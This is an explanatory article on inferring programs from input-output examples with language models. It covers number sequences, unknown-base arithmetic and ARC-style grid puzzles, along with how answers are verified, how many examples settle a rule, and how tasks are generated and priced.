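# Inferring programs from examples with language models: number sequences, arithmetic and grid transformations

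## What is it to infer a program from examples?

Program induction is the task of finding a program that reproduces a few examples and also gives the right output on new inputs. A hidden rule generates the examples, and the learner sees only what the rule does to those few inputs. The learner can be a search algorithm, a person on a help forum or, as in much recent work, a language model, which is a neural network that has learned to continue text by training on a very large amount of text, including program code.

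Three families of task come up again and again. A number sequence is the simplest. The model reads

```
2, 4, 10, 28, 82
```

and must return a program that takes a position n, counted from 0, and gives the term at that position.

An arithmetic task consists of a few sums in a number system with no name attached:

```
76 + 76 = 174
25 + 14 = 41
```

In *Inductive or Deductive?*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) gave two OpenAI models the sum 76 + 76 = 174 and asked for a Python function called solver() that adds any two numerals in the same way. The sum is in base 8. Six and six make twelve, but the last digit is 4, so eight has been carried into the next column.

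In a grid task the examples are small pictures, with a number for each colour. A pair might look like this:

```
input      output
1 0 0      0 0 1
1 1 0      0 1 1
0 0 2      2 0 0
```

The model must return a program that makes the same change to other grids. This one flips the picture from left to right.

In Python, correct answers to all of these fit on a line each (the "o" tells Python to write a number in base 8):

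```
def term(n):     return 3**n + 1
def add(a, b):   return format(int(a, 8) + int(b, 8), "o")
def flip(grid):  return [row[::-1] for row in grid]
```

The tasks look different but have the same form, a list of inputs with their outputs. In a number sequence, the inputs are the positions, as Li and Ellis (2024) note in *Is Programming by Example Solved by LLMs?*, so 2, 4, 10 means that input 0 gives 2, input 1 gives 4 and input 2 gives 10. A demonstration is an input shown to the model together with its correct output. The target rule, which the model is never shown, is the rule that produced the outputs.

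### Induction, deduction and code written to a description

Induction is reasoning from cases to a rule, while deduction is reasoning from a rule to cases. If a model is told that sums are in base 8 and asked for 33 + 52, it only has to apply a rule it already has to get 105. If it is shown some sums without being told the base, it has to find the rule before it can apply it.

Tests of language models easily mix inferring a rule with applying it. Suppose the model sees the sums and replies that 33 + 52 is 115. It may have inferred the wrong base, since 115 would be right in base 7, or it may have inferred base 8 correctly and made a mistake in carrying. We can't tell which from the reply alone. Cheng and colleagues separated the two steps by having the model write a function and running it on the test sums with a Python interpreter, so the model did no arithmetic itself. This way, GPT-3.5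 and GPT-4 reached perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on most of the tasks. The same models did worse when they were given the rule in words and had to apply it themselves, especially when the rule was unfamiliar, such as addition outside base ten.

Those are old models, and the induction was narrow. The prompt specified addition in an unknown base, so the models only had to find one number, the base. Cheng and colleagues also deliberately chose tasks that only one function would fit.

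Program induction also differs from the more familiar kind of coding with language models, where someone describes a program in words and the model writes it. In one example from Li and Ellis, the program subtracts the smallest number in a list from every number in it. A programmer could ask for that function in words, but in program induction the model is given only examples. Here [4, 2, 8] becomes [2, 0, 6], [9, 9, 9, 9] becomes [0, 0, 0, 0] and [-7, 0, 2] becomes [0, 7, 9], and the model has to work out the subtraction.

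In practice the distinction is a matter of degree, because examples can come with words that hint at the rule. "You are asked to add two numbers" is already a large hint, and even a function's name can reveal the rule. For this reason, Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, ran their tests on a version of their benchmark that replaces every function name with a generic one.

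### Scoring by running the program

A candidate program is a program that a model proposes as the rule. A candidate p is consistent if it reproduces every demonstration, meaning that p(X_i) = Y_i for every i, where X_1 to X_n are the inputs and Y_1 to Y_n are the outputs. To count as a solution, it must be consistent and also be right on the held-out cases, which are further inputs whose correct outputs the tester keeps from the model. Li and Ellis count a problem as solved only if the program gets every held-out case right.

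Many programs that fit the examples fail on held-out cases, since any finite set of examples fits infinitely many programs. *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes a spreadsheet user who wanted to extract phone numbers from untidy text and posted some examples on a help forum. The rows that the expert who replied had not seen served as held-out cases. The expert's first program took the twelve characters after the first closing square bracket, which fitted the examples but failed on a row with no bracket. The second took the first hyphen, with three characters to its left and eight to its right, and failed on a row containing the name GEDA-MARY. The third searched for text of the form ???-???-???? and worked on the user's sheet.

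Li and Ellis measured the difference on a benchmark of text-editing tasks. They fine-tuned an existing model with 33 billion parameters, which means they trained it further on tasks of this kind. The model wrote at least one fully correct program for 88% of the problems. When they picked at random among its consistent programs, they got a correct one for 82%.

A verifier, the code that accepts or rejects an answer, runs the program on each held-out input and compares its output with the stored one, so no human judge is needed. Some programs crash and others never finish, and no general method can tell in advance which ones will finish. Chan and Cotterell therefore run every program under a time limit and record a crash or timeout as a special error output.

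The verifier ignores the text of the program because programs that look very different can compute the same function. For the earlier sequence 2, 4, 10, 28, 82, one model might output 3^n + 1, and another might output a loop that starts from a(0) = 2 and applies a(n) = 3a(n-1) - 2. Both programs give 2 at n = 0. If a(n-1) equals 3^(n-1) + 1, then 3a(n-1) - 2 equals 3^n + 3 - 2, which is 3^n + 1. Agreement at one position therefore implies agreement at the next, so the programs agree at every position.

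The entry *a(n) = 3^n + 1* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database, lists both rules and several more. One is a(n) = 4a(n-1) - 3a(n-2). Another defines a(n) as the number of (n + 1)-digit base-3 numbers that contain an even number of zeros. A scorer that compared program text with a stored solution would reject nearly all of these correct rules.

A program that counted numerals one at a time would have to go through about 400 trillion of them at n = 30, so it would exceed any reasonable time limit even if it were correct. A fair task should also specify where n starts, because if it starts at 1, the first term of 3^n + 1 is 4 and every term is one place off.

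A short proof answered the question for 3^n + 1, but a verifier cannot count on finding one. No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function; Chan and Cotterell cite a 1953 theorem of Henry Gordon Rice for this. A tester can instead compare outputs on a finite sample of inputs. A program that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs passes m random held-out cases with probability (1 - ε)^m. If it is wrong on a tenth of inputs, it passes ten cases about 35% of the time and fifty cases about 0.5% of the time.

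Random test cases are less likely to catch a program that fails only on rare inputs. For CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 Python functions, Chan and Cotterell follow the benchmark's creators in using a differential tester, which searches for an input on which the candidate program and the target rule disagree. Whether such rare disagreements matter depends on who will use the program. In the phone-number case, a pattern that accepted only digits, or even only numbers beginning with 865, might have produced the same results on that user's sheet. Gulwani calls such programs observationally equivalent over the inputs at hand, although they differ as functions.

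### What a program adds to an answer

The tester could more simply ask for the next term and mark the model's reply, 244, right or wrong. This is direct prediction, which the literature calls transduction. The best-known grid test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), requires only this. As Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025*, the test taker submits output grids, and writing a program is only one way to produce them. Some researchers use the terms differently. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (2026) defines program induction itself as predicting the output for a new input from a set of example pairs.

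A program can be tested on as many held-out cases as the tester cares to compute. One correct guess at the sixth term of a sequence might be luck, but a program's rule must also give the correct sixtieth term. A spreadsheet user needs the program to work on unseen cases because the examples cover only a few rows and the program has to handle the rest.

The model can also test a program before submitting it, by checking whether it reproduces 2, 4, 10, 28, 82. This often exposes a wrong program before any held-out case is used. The demonstrations offer no such check on a bare answer like 244.

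People can also read a program. Li and Ellis show one that their model wrote from the examples NY to New York and CA to California. It contains a table of state names, including names such as Alabama that were not in the examples and must have come from the model's prior knowledge. A reader of the code can see where the answers come from and check the table for gaps, whereas a list of correct outputs would not show their source. However, the model must also express the rule as working code, and it can fail at this step.

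### Where the task comes from

The idea is as old as artificial intelligence. *An Inductive Inference Machine* (Solomonoff, 1956), a manuscript circulated at the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop, described a machine that would learn arithmetic from correctly worked examples. Each example was a seven-by-ten array of symbols. Some arrays showed a row of binary digits after an equals sign, with an exact copy below it. Others showed a row after a tilde, with the same row below it but every 0 and 1 swapped. The machine then had to fill in the blanks in another array. To do so, it collected small patterns of neighbouring symbols that had predicted well in the past and combined them into new ones. Solomonoff wrote that it could learn only the most elementary operations, but the set-up resembles today's arithmetic and grid tasks.

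The general theory followed in the 1960s. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, treated induction as extrapolating a long sequence of symbols. One version of the theory gave each sequence a prior probability based on the length of the inputs that make a universal computer print it. In 1967 Mark Gold asked when a learner can identify a language from data. Gold's learner receives one piece of data at a time and guesses the language after each. A class of languages is learnable if, for every language in it, the guesses eventually settle on the right one. Gold found that even the class of regular languages, those that a regular expression can describe, is not learnable when the learner sees only strings that belong to the language. A learner that is also told which strings do not belong can learn a much richer class.

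Working systems appeared in the 1970s. *Inferring LISP Programs from Examples* (Shaw and colleagues, 1975) presented a program that inferred certain recursive LISP functions from a single input and its output. Two years later, Summers described THESYS in *A Methodology for LISP Program Construction from Examples*. THESYS worked out how each example could have been produced, expressed the regularity between them as a recurrence relation, and turned that into a recursive program. There was still a gap between theory and practice in 1983, when the survey *Inductive Inference* called a complete and applicable theory "still a distant goal".

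This line of work came to be known as programming by example, and it reached the general public through Excel. Gulwani studied help forums and found that people who wanted a text-processing program mostly explained it with examples. The resulting system searched for programs in a domain-specific language, a small programming language with operations suited to one kind of task. This one could cut out and join pieces of text, with restricted patterns, conditions and loops. The system took less than a tenth of a second per round on average and typically needed one to four rounds of examples. Microsoft shipped the work as part of the Flash Fill feature in Office 2013.

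In 2019, François Chollet proposed defining general intelligence as the ability to acquire new skills efficiently, and published ARC, a collection of grid tasks, as a first attempt to measure it. Each task follows a different logic, which is meant to make it impossible to prepare for any of them in advance.

Language models trained on code then removed the need for a special language, because they can propose programs in Python, which can in principle express any computable rule. In 2024 Li and Ellis found that models with only general training did poorly on programming by example, but that fine-tuned ones did far better on problems like those in their training data, though they usually needed tens or hundreds of attempts at each. A language as small as Flash Fill's, however, excludes most unwanted programs before the search begins. In Python nearly all of them remain possible, so the choice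 among those that fit the examples depends on the probabilities the model gives them.

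## How many examples does it take to settle a rule?

The sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 looks like repeated doubling, which would make the next term 32, but it also fits a rule that gives 31. Under that rule, the nth term is the number of regions formed in a disc when straight lines join every pair of n points on its edge and no three lines cross at the same spot inside. Five points give 16 regions, and six give 31. OEIS's *A000127* lists the counts as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31, 57, 99 and so on.

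Any integer can follow 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Let n start at 0, and let C(n, 5) be the number of ways to choose 5 things out of n. The rule 2^n + k·C(n, 5) gives these five terms for every integer k, because C(n, 5) is zero until n reaches 5. At n = 5 it is 1, so the next term is 32 + k. With k = -1 the rule matches the circle counts for six terms and then gives 58, where the circle gives 57. The same method works after a hundred terms, with C(n, 100) in place of C(n, 5). In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald makes the point with curves, noting that for any m points on a graph, some polynomial of degree m - 1 goes exactly through all of them. The circle counts are given by the polynomial of degree 4 that goes through the first five powers of two.

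The number of examples needed to settle a rule depends on which rules are possible. In *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*, Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026) used a list of 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another, for instance by reversing it or flipping every bit. After eight or more examples, the chance that some other rule on the list fits them all but disagrees on the next is at most 1%. That is plausible, since picking one rule out of 100 takes less than 7 bits of information, and a single eight-bit output can carry more than that. Some rules provide much less information per example, such as one that replaces the whole string with its most common bit, so each output carries at most one bit.

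There is no such list for Python, and a learner that writes Python needs some way to rank the programs that fit.

### Likely programs and short programs

In Bayesian terms the ranking is a prior, which gives every program f a probability p0(f) before any data arrive. The demonstrations D turn it into a posterior. A program either reproduces an example or it doesn't, so the update that Chan and Cotterell use is simple:

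```
p(f | D) = p0(f) / (total p0 of all programs consistent with D)   if f is consistent with D
p(f | D) = 0                                                      otherwise
```

Under this rule, examples can only eliminate programs, not reorder the ones that survive. Suppose doubling starts with a probability of 1/1,000 and the circle rule with 1/100,000. Doubling is still 100 times as likely after five terms, because both rules fit all five. Without the sixth term, the choice between them depends only on the prior. If the sixth term is 31, the probability of doubling drops to zero.

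One way to get a prior is to favour short programs. Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length principle in 1978. Broadly, according to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), the best explanation of some data is the shortest description of them. In the simplest version, which Grünwald sets out, the learner picks the hypothesis H that minimises L(H) + L(D|H). L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis, and L(D|H) is the number needed to write down the data given the hypothesis, for example by listing its errors. A consistent program makes no errors on the demonstrations, so only its own length counts.

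Minimising description length is the same as maximising the Bayesian posterior under the prior 2^(-L(H)), as *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* points out. This is because an efficient code uses log2(1/p) bits for something with probability p. Each bit saved doubles the probability, so a program that is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times as likely.

The idea has two problems if the descriptions are programs in a general-purpose language. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every set of data, and the answer depends on the language. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for the same data differ by at most a constant. That constant hardly matters for a long sequence, but it can decide the answer when there are only five numbers. In a language with a built-in function for cutting up circles, the shortest program might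 well be one that gives 31 as the next number. Grünwald describes the usual solution, which is to use a weaker language in which a computer can always find the shortest description, and to accept that it will miss some regularities.

Program length also bears directly on the number of examples. Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, use a classical bound for rules with two possible outputs. The learner goes through all programs from the shortest up and returns the first one that fits m randomly drawn examples. If some program of L characters computes the target rule, and the alphabet has A characters, then with probability at least 1 - δ the returned program is wrong on at most this fraction of inputs:

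```
(L·ln A + ln(2L²/δ)) / m
```

For a program of 20 characters, an alphabet of 128 and δ = 0.05, the numerator of the bound is about 107, so about 1,070 examples guarantee an error of at most 10%. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the program, but the number of strings to search grows exponentially, and there are already about 1.2 × 10^21 strings of ten characters. 1,070 examples is also a lot for such a short program. The bound is so high because it treats all strings of the same length as equally plausible, including gibberish.

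### Counting bits and terms

Ganeshan (2026), in *Where Induction Runs Out*, worked out exactly how many terms one simple learner needs for a number sequence. Its language contains only recurrences, which are equations that link neighbouring terms:

```
p_0(n)·s(n) + p_1(n)·s(n+1) + ... + p_r(n)·s(n+r) = 0
```

The order r is the number of earlier terms used to compute the next one. Each p_i is a polynomial in n with whole-number coefficients, and the degree d is the highest power of n allowed in any p_i. In the Fibonacci sequence 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, each term is the sum of the two before it, so s(n) + s(n+1) - s(n+2) = 0. The order is 2, and the degree is 0 because no p_i depends on n. The factorials follow s(n+1) = (n+1)·s(n), which has order 1 and degree 1.

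The learner reads a sequence one term at a time. After each term it compares the cheapest recurrence that fits everything so far with a lookup table that simply stores the terms, and it keeps whichever takes fewer bits. A whole number k costs 2·floor(log2(k+1)) + 1 bits, so 0 costs one bit, 1 and 2 cost three, and 3 to 6 cost five. Coefficients and terms can be negative, so they cost one more bit for the sign. The Fibonacci recurrence then comes to 22 bits:

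| Part of the description | Bits |
|---|---|
| Order 2 | 3 |
| Degree 0 | 1 |
| Coefficients 1, 1 and -1 | 4 + 4 + 4 |
| First two terms, 0 and 1 | 2 + 4 |
| Total | 22 |

The 22-bit program can generate any number of terms, while the lookup table grows with each term added. Under the same encoding, the table takes 19 bits for the first four Fibonacci numbers, 25 for the first five and 759 for the first 34.

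The recurrence is already cheaper at five terms, but the learner doesn't accept it until the seventh. The delay is a guard against coincidence. A recurrence of order 2 and degree 0 has three unknown coefficients, and every run of three neighbouring terms supplies one equation for them. With very few equations, some set of coefficients will fit almost anything. Ganeshan therefore requires more equations than unknowns and calls the surplus the slack, s, which is 2 in these experiments. In general there are (r+1)(d+1) unknown coefficients, and n terms supply n - r equations. The smallest number of terms that will do is

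```
n = (r + 1)(d + 1) + s + r
```

The Fibonacci sequence needs (2 + 1)(0 + 1) + 2 + 2 = 7 terms. The factorials also need 7, and doubling, with order 1 and degree 0, needs 5.

Of the 61 well-known sequences in Ganeshan's first test, 46 follow a recurrence of this kind. The formula gave the exact number of terms for 41 of them and was off by one for the other five. This is a little less impressive than it sounds, since the formula mostly restates the slack built into the learner. The more informative result is that the comparison with the lookup table never delayed the learner, which already ranked the recurrence above the table whenever it had enough terms to pin the recurrence down.

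Larger numbers make no difference either. A lookup table for the first 34 factorials takes 3,519 bits, against 315 for the first 34 natural numbers, so a rule for the factorials saves far more. Yet the learner finds both rules at the seventh term. To see why, Ganeshan started the Fibonacci recurrence from 0 and k instead of 0 and 1, and raised k step by step to 10^12. The lookup table grew from 759 bits to 3,377. The recurrence's description also grew, from 22 bits to 98, because it includes the first two terms, one of which is k. Both became about 4.4 times as long, and the learner still needed seven terms.

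Ganeshan recommends the formula as a measure of difficulty for benchmarks. One advantage of the formula is that it rates a famous sequence no easier than an obscure one with the same order and degree. Ganeshan also used the learner to sort sequences for a test of three language models.

### Rules that fit at first

The learner needs five terms to select doubling, and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 has exactly five. In the code above, the doubling recurrence takes 16 bits, while a lookup table for those five terms takes 37. If the next term is 31, the learner must reject doubling, and six terms are too few for it to select a more complicated rule.

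Ganeshan calls such an opening a deceptive prefix, because the first few terms fit a simpler rule than the one that governs the whole sequence. Repeating the block 0101010 produces one. The digits alternate for seven terms, and at the seventh the learner adopts a recurrence for alternation. The eighth term is another 0, which refutes that recurrence. The true rule, repetition with period 7, has order 7 and so needs 8 + 2 + 7 = 17 terms. From the eighth term to the sixteenth, the learner has no rule and stores every digit.

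The learner changed its recurrence on only two of the 61 well-known sequences. Ganeshan then ran it on 20,000 sequences from the encyclopedia, using 30 terms of each. For 2,780 of them, some recurrence fitted all 30 terms, and for 315 of those the learner had changed its recurrence along the way. The formula was exact for 92% of the sequences on which the learner never changed its recurrence and for none of the 315 on which it did.

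A further 1,887 sequences fitted a recurrence early on but fitted none by the thirtieth term. They might have had a complicated recurrence that takes more than 30 terms to find, so Ganeshan tried again with every term the encyclopedia lists for them. Only 29 had one. Another 1,698, or 90%, still had none with 40 terms or more, and the remaining 160 were too short to tell. The early fits were mostly luck, because a simple recurrence will often happen to fit a handful of terms, even though most sequences in the encyclopedia follow no recurrence of this kind.

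Ganeshan's abstract gives the 90% as the share of all early fits that fail, but the 1,887 sequences were included because their early fit had already failed. Counting the 2,780 that did have a recurrence at 30 terms, about 60% of the sequences that ever fitted one still had one at the end. "None" also means only that there was no recurrence up to order 6 and degree 4. The primes follow no recurrence with polynomial coefficients, of any order, but a few lines of Python can generate them. A learner that writes Python can find such rules, but it also has many more ways to fit a short prefix by accident.

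### Choosing the next example

So far the learner has had to take the examples in the order they come. If it can pick an input and get the target rule's output for it, it can pick one on which the programs that still fit the examples disagree. Chan and Cotterell study this setting.

Their method first sorts programs into groups. Exact equivalence can't be checked in general, so they draw a random sample of N inputs and put two programs in the same group if their outputs agree on every input. The learner needs no correct outputs for this step, because it only compares candidate programs with each other.

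A program in the same group as the target rule can still be wrong on inputs outside the sample. With probability at least 1 - δ, every program f in that group is wrong on at most this fraction of inputs:

```
(ln(1/p0(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / N
```

For a program with a prior probability of 1/1,000, a sample of 64 inputs and δ = 0.05, the bound on its error rate is (6.9 + 3.0)/64, or about 15%. With 256 inputs, the bound falls to about 4%. If the prior is 1/1,000,000, the bound with 64 inputs is 26%.

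A program that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs agrees with the target on all N random examples with probability at most e^(-Nε). Setting this probability equal to δ·p0(f) and solving for ε gives the bound. Each program gets a share of the permitted risk in proportion to its prior, and the priors add up to 1, so the total risk is at most δ. The formula is nearly the same as that of Singhal and colleagues, with ln(1/p0(f)) in place of the length of the program. If a language model gives the right 20-character program a probability of 1/1,000, about 100 random examples guarantee an error of at most 10%, compared with 1,070 under the length-based formula.

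Chosen examples can do better still. The learner asks for the output with the greatest expected information gain, meaning the one that should most reduce its uncertainty about which group the target is in. Uncertainty here is entropy, measured in bits. Each program predicts one definite output for each input, so the expected gain is just the entropy of the predictions. Suppose three rules are left after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16:

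| Rule | Probability | Sixth term | Seventh term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 1/2 | 32 | 64 |
| 2^n - C(n, 5) | 1/4 | 31 | 58 |
| Circle regions | 1/4 | 31 | 57 |

The sixth term would be 32 or 31 with equal probability, so seeing it would give the learner 1 bit of information. The seventh term would be different under each of the three rules and would give 1.5 bits, so the learner should ask for that one instead.

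The method stops when one group holds more than half of the probability, and returns a program from that group. If every answer gives at least one bit of information, the probability of the target's group at least doubles with each question, because that group always survives. Starting from 1/1,000, it passes one half after at most nine questions. A user who wants a smaller error needs a larger sample of inputs for comparing programs, but still needs at most nine questions as long as every answer gives at least one bit.

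The learner can still stop at the wrong program. Surviving groups keep their order of probability, as with doubling and the circle, so this happens exactly when a group that started with more probability than the target's group fits every answer so far. Good questions make that less likely, but they can't make up for a prior that puts nearly all the probability on one wrong guess.

### Ten examples of a Python function

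Chan and Cotterell tested the method on CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 Python functions. Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) built *CodeARC* by taking functions from three existing collections of programming exercises and removing the descriptions. The functions are 2 to 74 lines long. The model starts with ten examples and can then run the hidden function on inputs of its choice until it has seen 30. It can also submit up to two programs to the differential tester, which returns an input on which the program fails if it finds one. One version of the benchmark gives the functions generic names, and another shows their real names, such as is_palindrome.

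Wei and colleagues checked whether ten examples are enough to settle a rule, using the first program that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote for each task in the two versions. Of these programs, 67.6% reproduced all ten examples, but only 38.9% passed the tester. So more than four in ten of the programs that fitted all ten examples were wrong.

Extra examples and feedback from the tester helped somewhat. With the full allowance of both, o3-mini solved 59.5% of the tasks with real names and 52.7% of those without, the best result among 18 models in early 2025. Its success rate across both versions of the tasks was 51.3% when Wei and colleagues limited it to 10 examples and 56.1% when they allowed 30.

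Some failures are technical. In one case, the model had to write a function that checks a list for repeated elements. Its program compared the elements pair by pair, which worked on all the demonstrations. The tester then found a list with elements that Python can't put into a set. The target function raised an error on this list, but the model's program did not. The model switched to using a set and passed. Ten ordinary examples would rarely reveal such a detail.

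In the original set-up, the language model chooses its queries and when to stop. Chan and Cotterell's method makes those choices instead, using the language model as the prior and drawing 64 programs from it at a time. They ran six open models on the version without real names, starting from either one or ten demonstrations. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | One example: model decides | One example: new method | Ten examples: model decides | Ten examples: new method |
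|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 13.4 | 16.6 | 12.5 | 17.6 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 12.9 | 21.2 | 14.2 | 27.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.8 | 22.9 | 15.6 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.0 | 33.4 | 29.9 | 41.5 |
| Olmo3-7B | 6.4 | 24.0 | 11.3 | 33.2 |
| Ministral-8B | 23.9 | 17.0 | 26.4 | 22.6 |

Five of the six models improved with the new method, even though the original set-up allowed two calls to the tester and the new method allowed none. Ministral-8B got worse in both settings. The new method also used fewer examples in most cases. Starting from one example, Qwen2.5-7B saw an average of 9.0 examples instead of 19.5. The new method needs more computation, with 32 to 78 calls to the language model per task, compared with 5 to 10 for the original set-up. All six models are small, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, so the absolute scores are a poor guide to what the strongest systems can do.

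I would have expected the choice of questions to matter more than it did.

 

Chan and Cotterell's method solved almost as many tasks with randomly chosen inputs as with the most informative ones. For each model, the four ways of choosing inputs that they tried scored within about six percentage points of each other. Asking about the most informative inputs mainly reduced the number of examples needed, by about one per run compared with random inputs. Asking questions did help. Qwen2.5-32B solved 33.5% of the tasks with questions, and 21.7% when the method returned the most probable group's program without asking any.

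When the method started from one example, between 13% and 49% of runs, depending on the model, failed because none of the sampled programs fitted the answers. Choosing different questions can't fix that. In another 34% to 63% of runs, the method settled on a wrong program. The runs that returned a program had seen only 2.3 to 2.7 examples on average.

Chan and Cotterell attribute these early stops to poor calibration. In a well-calibrated prior, a group with a probability of 80% would contain the target about 80% of the time. For all six models, the most probable group contained the target far less often than its probability implied. If most of the sampled programs behave alike after one example, the method stops at once, whether or not they are right. Comparing programs on more inputs helps in part, because it splits groups of programs that behave alike on only a few inputs. As the number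 of inputs grew from 2 to 256, the method settled on the target's group less often, but when it did, the program was more likely to be correct.

Language models show a similar overconfidence when the task is described in words. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, gave three models programming exercises with ambiguous descriptions and sampled repeatedly. One exercise asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number of any kind every time, but the tests expected the largest integer. When the descriptions in one benchmark were made deliberately vague, the share of tasks on which a model consistently chose the same wrong reading rose from about 10% to over 50%. So agreement among a model's samples is weak evidence that the examples have ruled out other rules.

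Part of the poor calibration may come from the benchmark. Chan and Cotterell note that the CodeARC functions may not be the ones people would find most plausible. A prior that does badly on solutions to programming exercises, with their specific error cases, might do better on the rules that spreadsheet users have in mind.

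## How are the tasks generated, and why is that cheap?

People wrote the functions in CodeARC as programming exercises. A computer can also invent the rules. It picks one at random, runs it on some inputs and records the outputs, so it has the answer key before anyone attempts the task. Code that makes tasks this way is a generator. Most generators follow roughly these steps:

```
repeat:
    rule    = pick a rule
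    inputs  = pick 13 inputs
    outputs = run the rule on each input

    start again if the rule crashes or takes too long
    start again if the outputs are trivial
    start again if an earlier task behaves the same way
    start again if another known rule fits the first 3 pairs
                but disagrees on the other 10

    show the model the first 3 pairs
    keep the other 10, and score a program by running it on them
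```

Only the first two steps differ much between the three families. Here is a simple recipe for each:

```
sequence     rule:    pick a and b from -3 to 3;
                      each term is a times the one before, plus b
             inputs:  positions 0, 1, 2, ...
```

arithmetic   rule:    pick a base from 5 to 9; add in that base
             inputs:  random pairs of numerals

grid         rule:    pick one or two steps from a list of flips,
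                      turns and colour swaps
             inputs:  random grids
```

With a first term of 2, a = 3 and b = -2, the sequence recipe gives the familiar 2, 4, 10, 28, 82.

The filters remove many sequences. If every sequence starts at 1, 24 of the 49 choices of a and b give a sequence that is constant after the first term, alternates between two values or changes by the same amount each time. Six of the 49 give 1, 1, 1, ..., so five of those six are duplicates.

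Ambiguity is harder to spot. The sum 21 + 13 = 34 is correct in every base from 5 to 9, because nothing carries, so you can't work out the base from sums like that. The generator can catch this by trying all five bases on the demonstrations. Grids have the same problem. If every demonstration grid is symmetrical from top to bottom, a left-right flip and a half turn give the same output.

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, present a library of more than 100 generators with matching verifiers. One of its tasks uses grids with a single row:

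```
0 0 0 2 9 2 3 4 4 0   ->   2 9 2 3 4 4 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 4 4 2 1 1 0   ->   0 4 4 2 1 1 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 7 9 4 9 1 0 0   ->   7 9 4 9 1 0 0 0 0 0
```

The coloured cells move three places to the left. In the first and third rows they also end up at the left edge, so only the second row rules out "move everything to the edge". The held-out row is 0 0 0 0 0 1 5 0 0 0, and the right answer is 0 0 1 5 0 0 0 0 0 0. If the cells had ended up at the left edge in all three demonstrations, a model could reasonably have put the 1 and the 5 there too, and the verifier would have rejected its answer.

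### A generator for every grid puzzle

Flips and colour swaps are easy to sample, but the puzzles in ARC are much more varied, and somebody has to write a generator for each one. Hodel (2024) wrote generators for all 400 public training puzzles in a project called re-ARC, described in *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation*.

Each of Hodel's generators is a Python function that returns a new input grid and its output. The median generator is 40 lines long. A generator picks the height, the width, the colours and the number of objects separately, from as wide a range as the puzzle seems to allow. To draw an object, a typical generator picks a size and adds neighbouring cells one at a time. To place the object, it picks a free spot and tries another if the object would cover something it shouldn't. Some rules are easier to run backwards, so for those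 the generator draws the output first and works out the input from it.

Every puzzle also has a reference solution, a second program that computes the output from the input alone. Hodel calls it a verifier. re-ARC keeps a generated example only if this program's output matches the generator's. This check is useful because a generator often draws both grids together and may use facts that the input doesn't show, such as the shape of an object hidden behind another one. The reference solutions also work on the original ARC examples, except for some in 11 of the 400 puzzles. A few of those 11 puzzles had mistakes in the original examples.

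Moffitt (2025), in *ARC-GEN*, covers the same 400 puzzles with a narrower aim, which is to make new examples that look like the old ones. In one puzzle, the input has three pink rectangles on a cyan grid of 15 by 15 cells, and some of the rectangles have holes. The output adds a green border around each rectangle and fills the holes with yellow. The generator works like this:

1. Pick a height and width from 2 to 7 cells for each rectangle, and a position.
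2. Start again if any two rectangles are too close together.
3. Cut holes in some of them, and start again if the holes are too small in total.
4. Paint the input and the output from the same list of rectangles and holes.

A program that solves the puzzle has to find the holes, while the generator already has their coordinates because it put them there. For this reason, Moffitt found most generators easier to write than solutions.

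A person can also set the choices in the first three steps by passing them as arguments. Moffitt worked out the settings that reproduce every original example of all 400 puzzles. This guards against generators that are too narrow to reproduce the originals, such as one that draws only rectangles without holes.

re-ARC errs in the other direction. Its version of this puzzle varies the number of rectangles, their colours and the size of the grid. Moffitt tested how much such changes matter with programs from an older project, BARC, that solve 108 of the puzzles. All 108 programs were right on ARC-GEN's examples, and only four were right on re-ARC's. Both generators are faithful to the original demonstrations, or very nearly so, but they extend them to different rules. Three or four pairs of grids leave that much open.

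Moffitt needed the new examples for the 2025 Google Code Golf Championship, a contest to write the shortest Python program that solves each puzzle. If the original examples had been the only test, contestants could have stored the answers in compressed form. Moffitt generated 100,000 examples, about 250 per puzzle, and a program that stored all those answers would be far too long to win.

### The price of a task

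Once a generator exists, examples cost almost nothing. re-ARC makes about 1,000 checked examples per second for the median puzzle, and every generator can make at least 10,000 different ones. Running the rule produces the answers, so nobody has to write them, and the verifier does the grading. By late 2025, solving a task cost far more than making one. Gemini 3 Pro used $0.81 of computing per task on ARC-AGI-2, the successor to the original ARC, according to Chollet and colleagues' ARC Prize report.

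ARC-AGI-2 was expensive. People made all of its tasks, which Chollet, Knoop and colleagues then tested on members of the public (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). They seated up to 34 people at a time in a conference room and paid each $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task solved. In total, 407 people took part in 515 sessions. Of their 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, 62% were correct.

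Base pay for 515 sessions was between $59,000 and $77,000, and bonuses added at most $41,000. Together, they come to $32 to $64 per test grid, excluding the cost of staff, rooms and the time spent inventing the tasks. Work on the collection began in late 2021.

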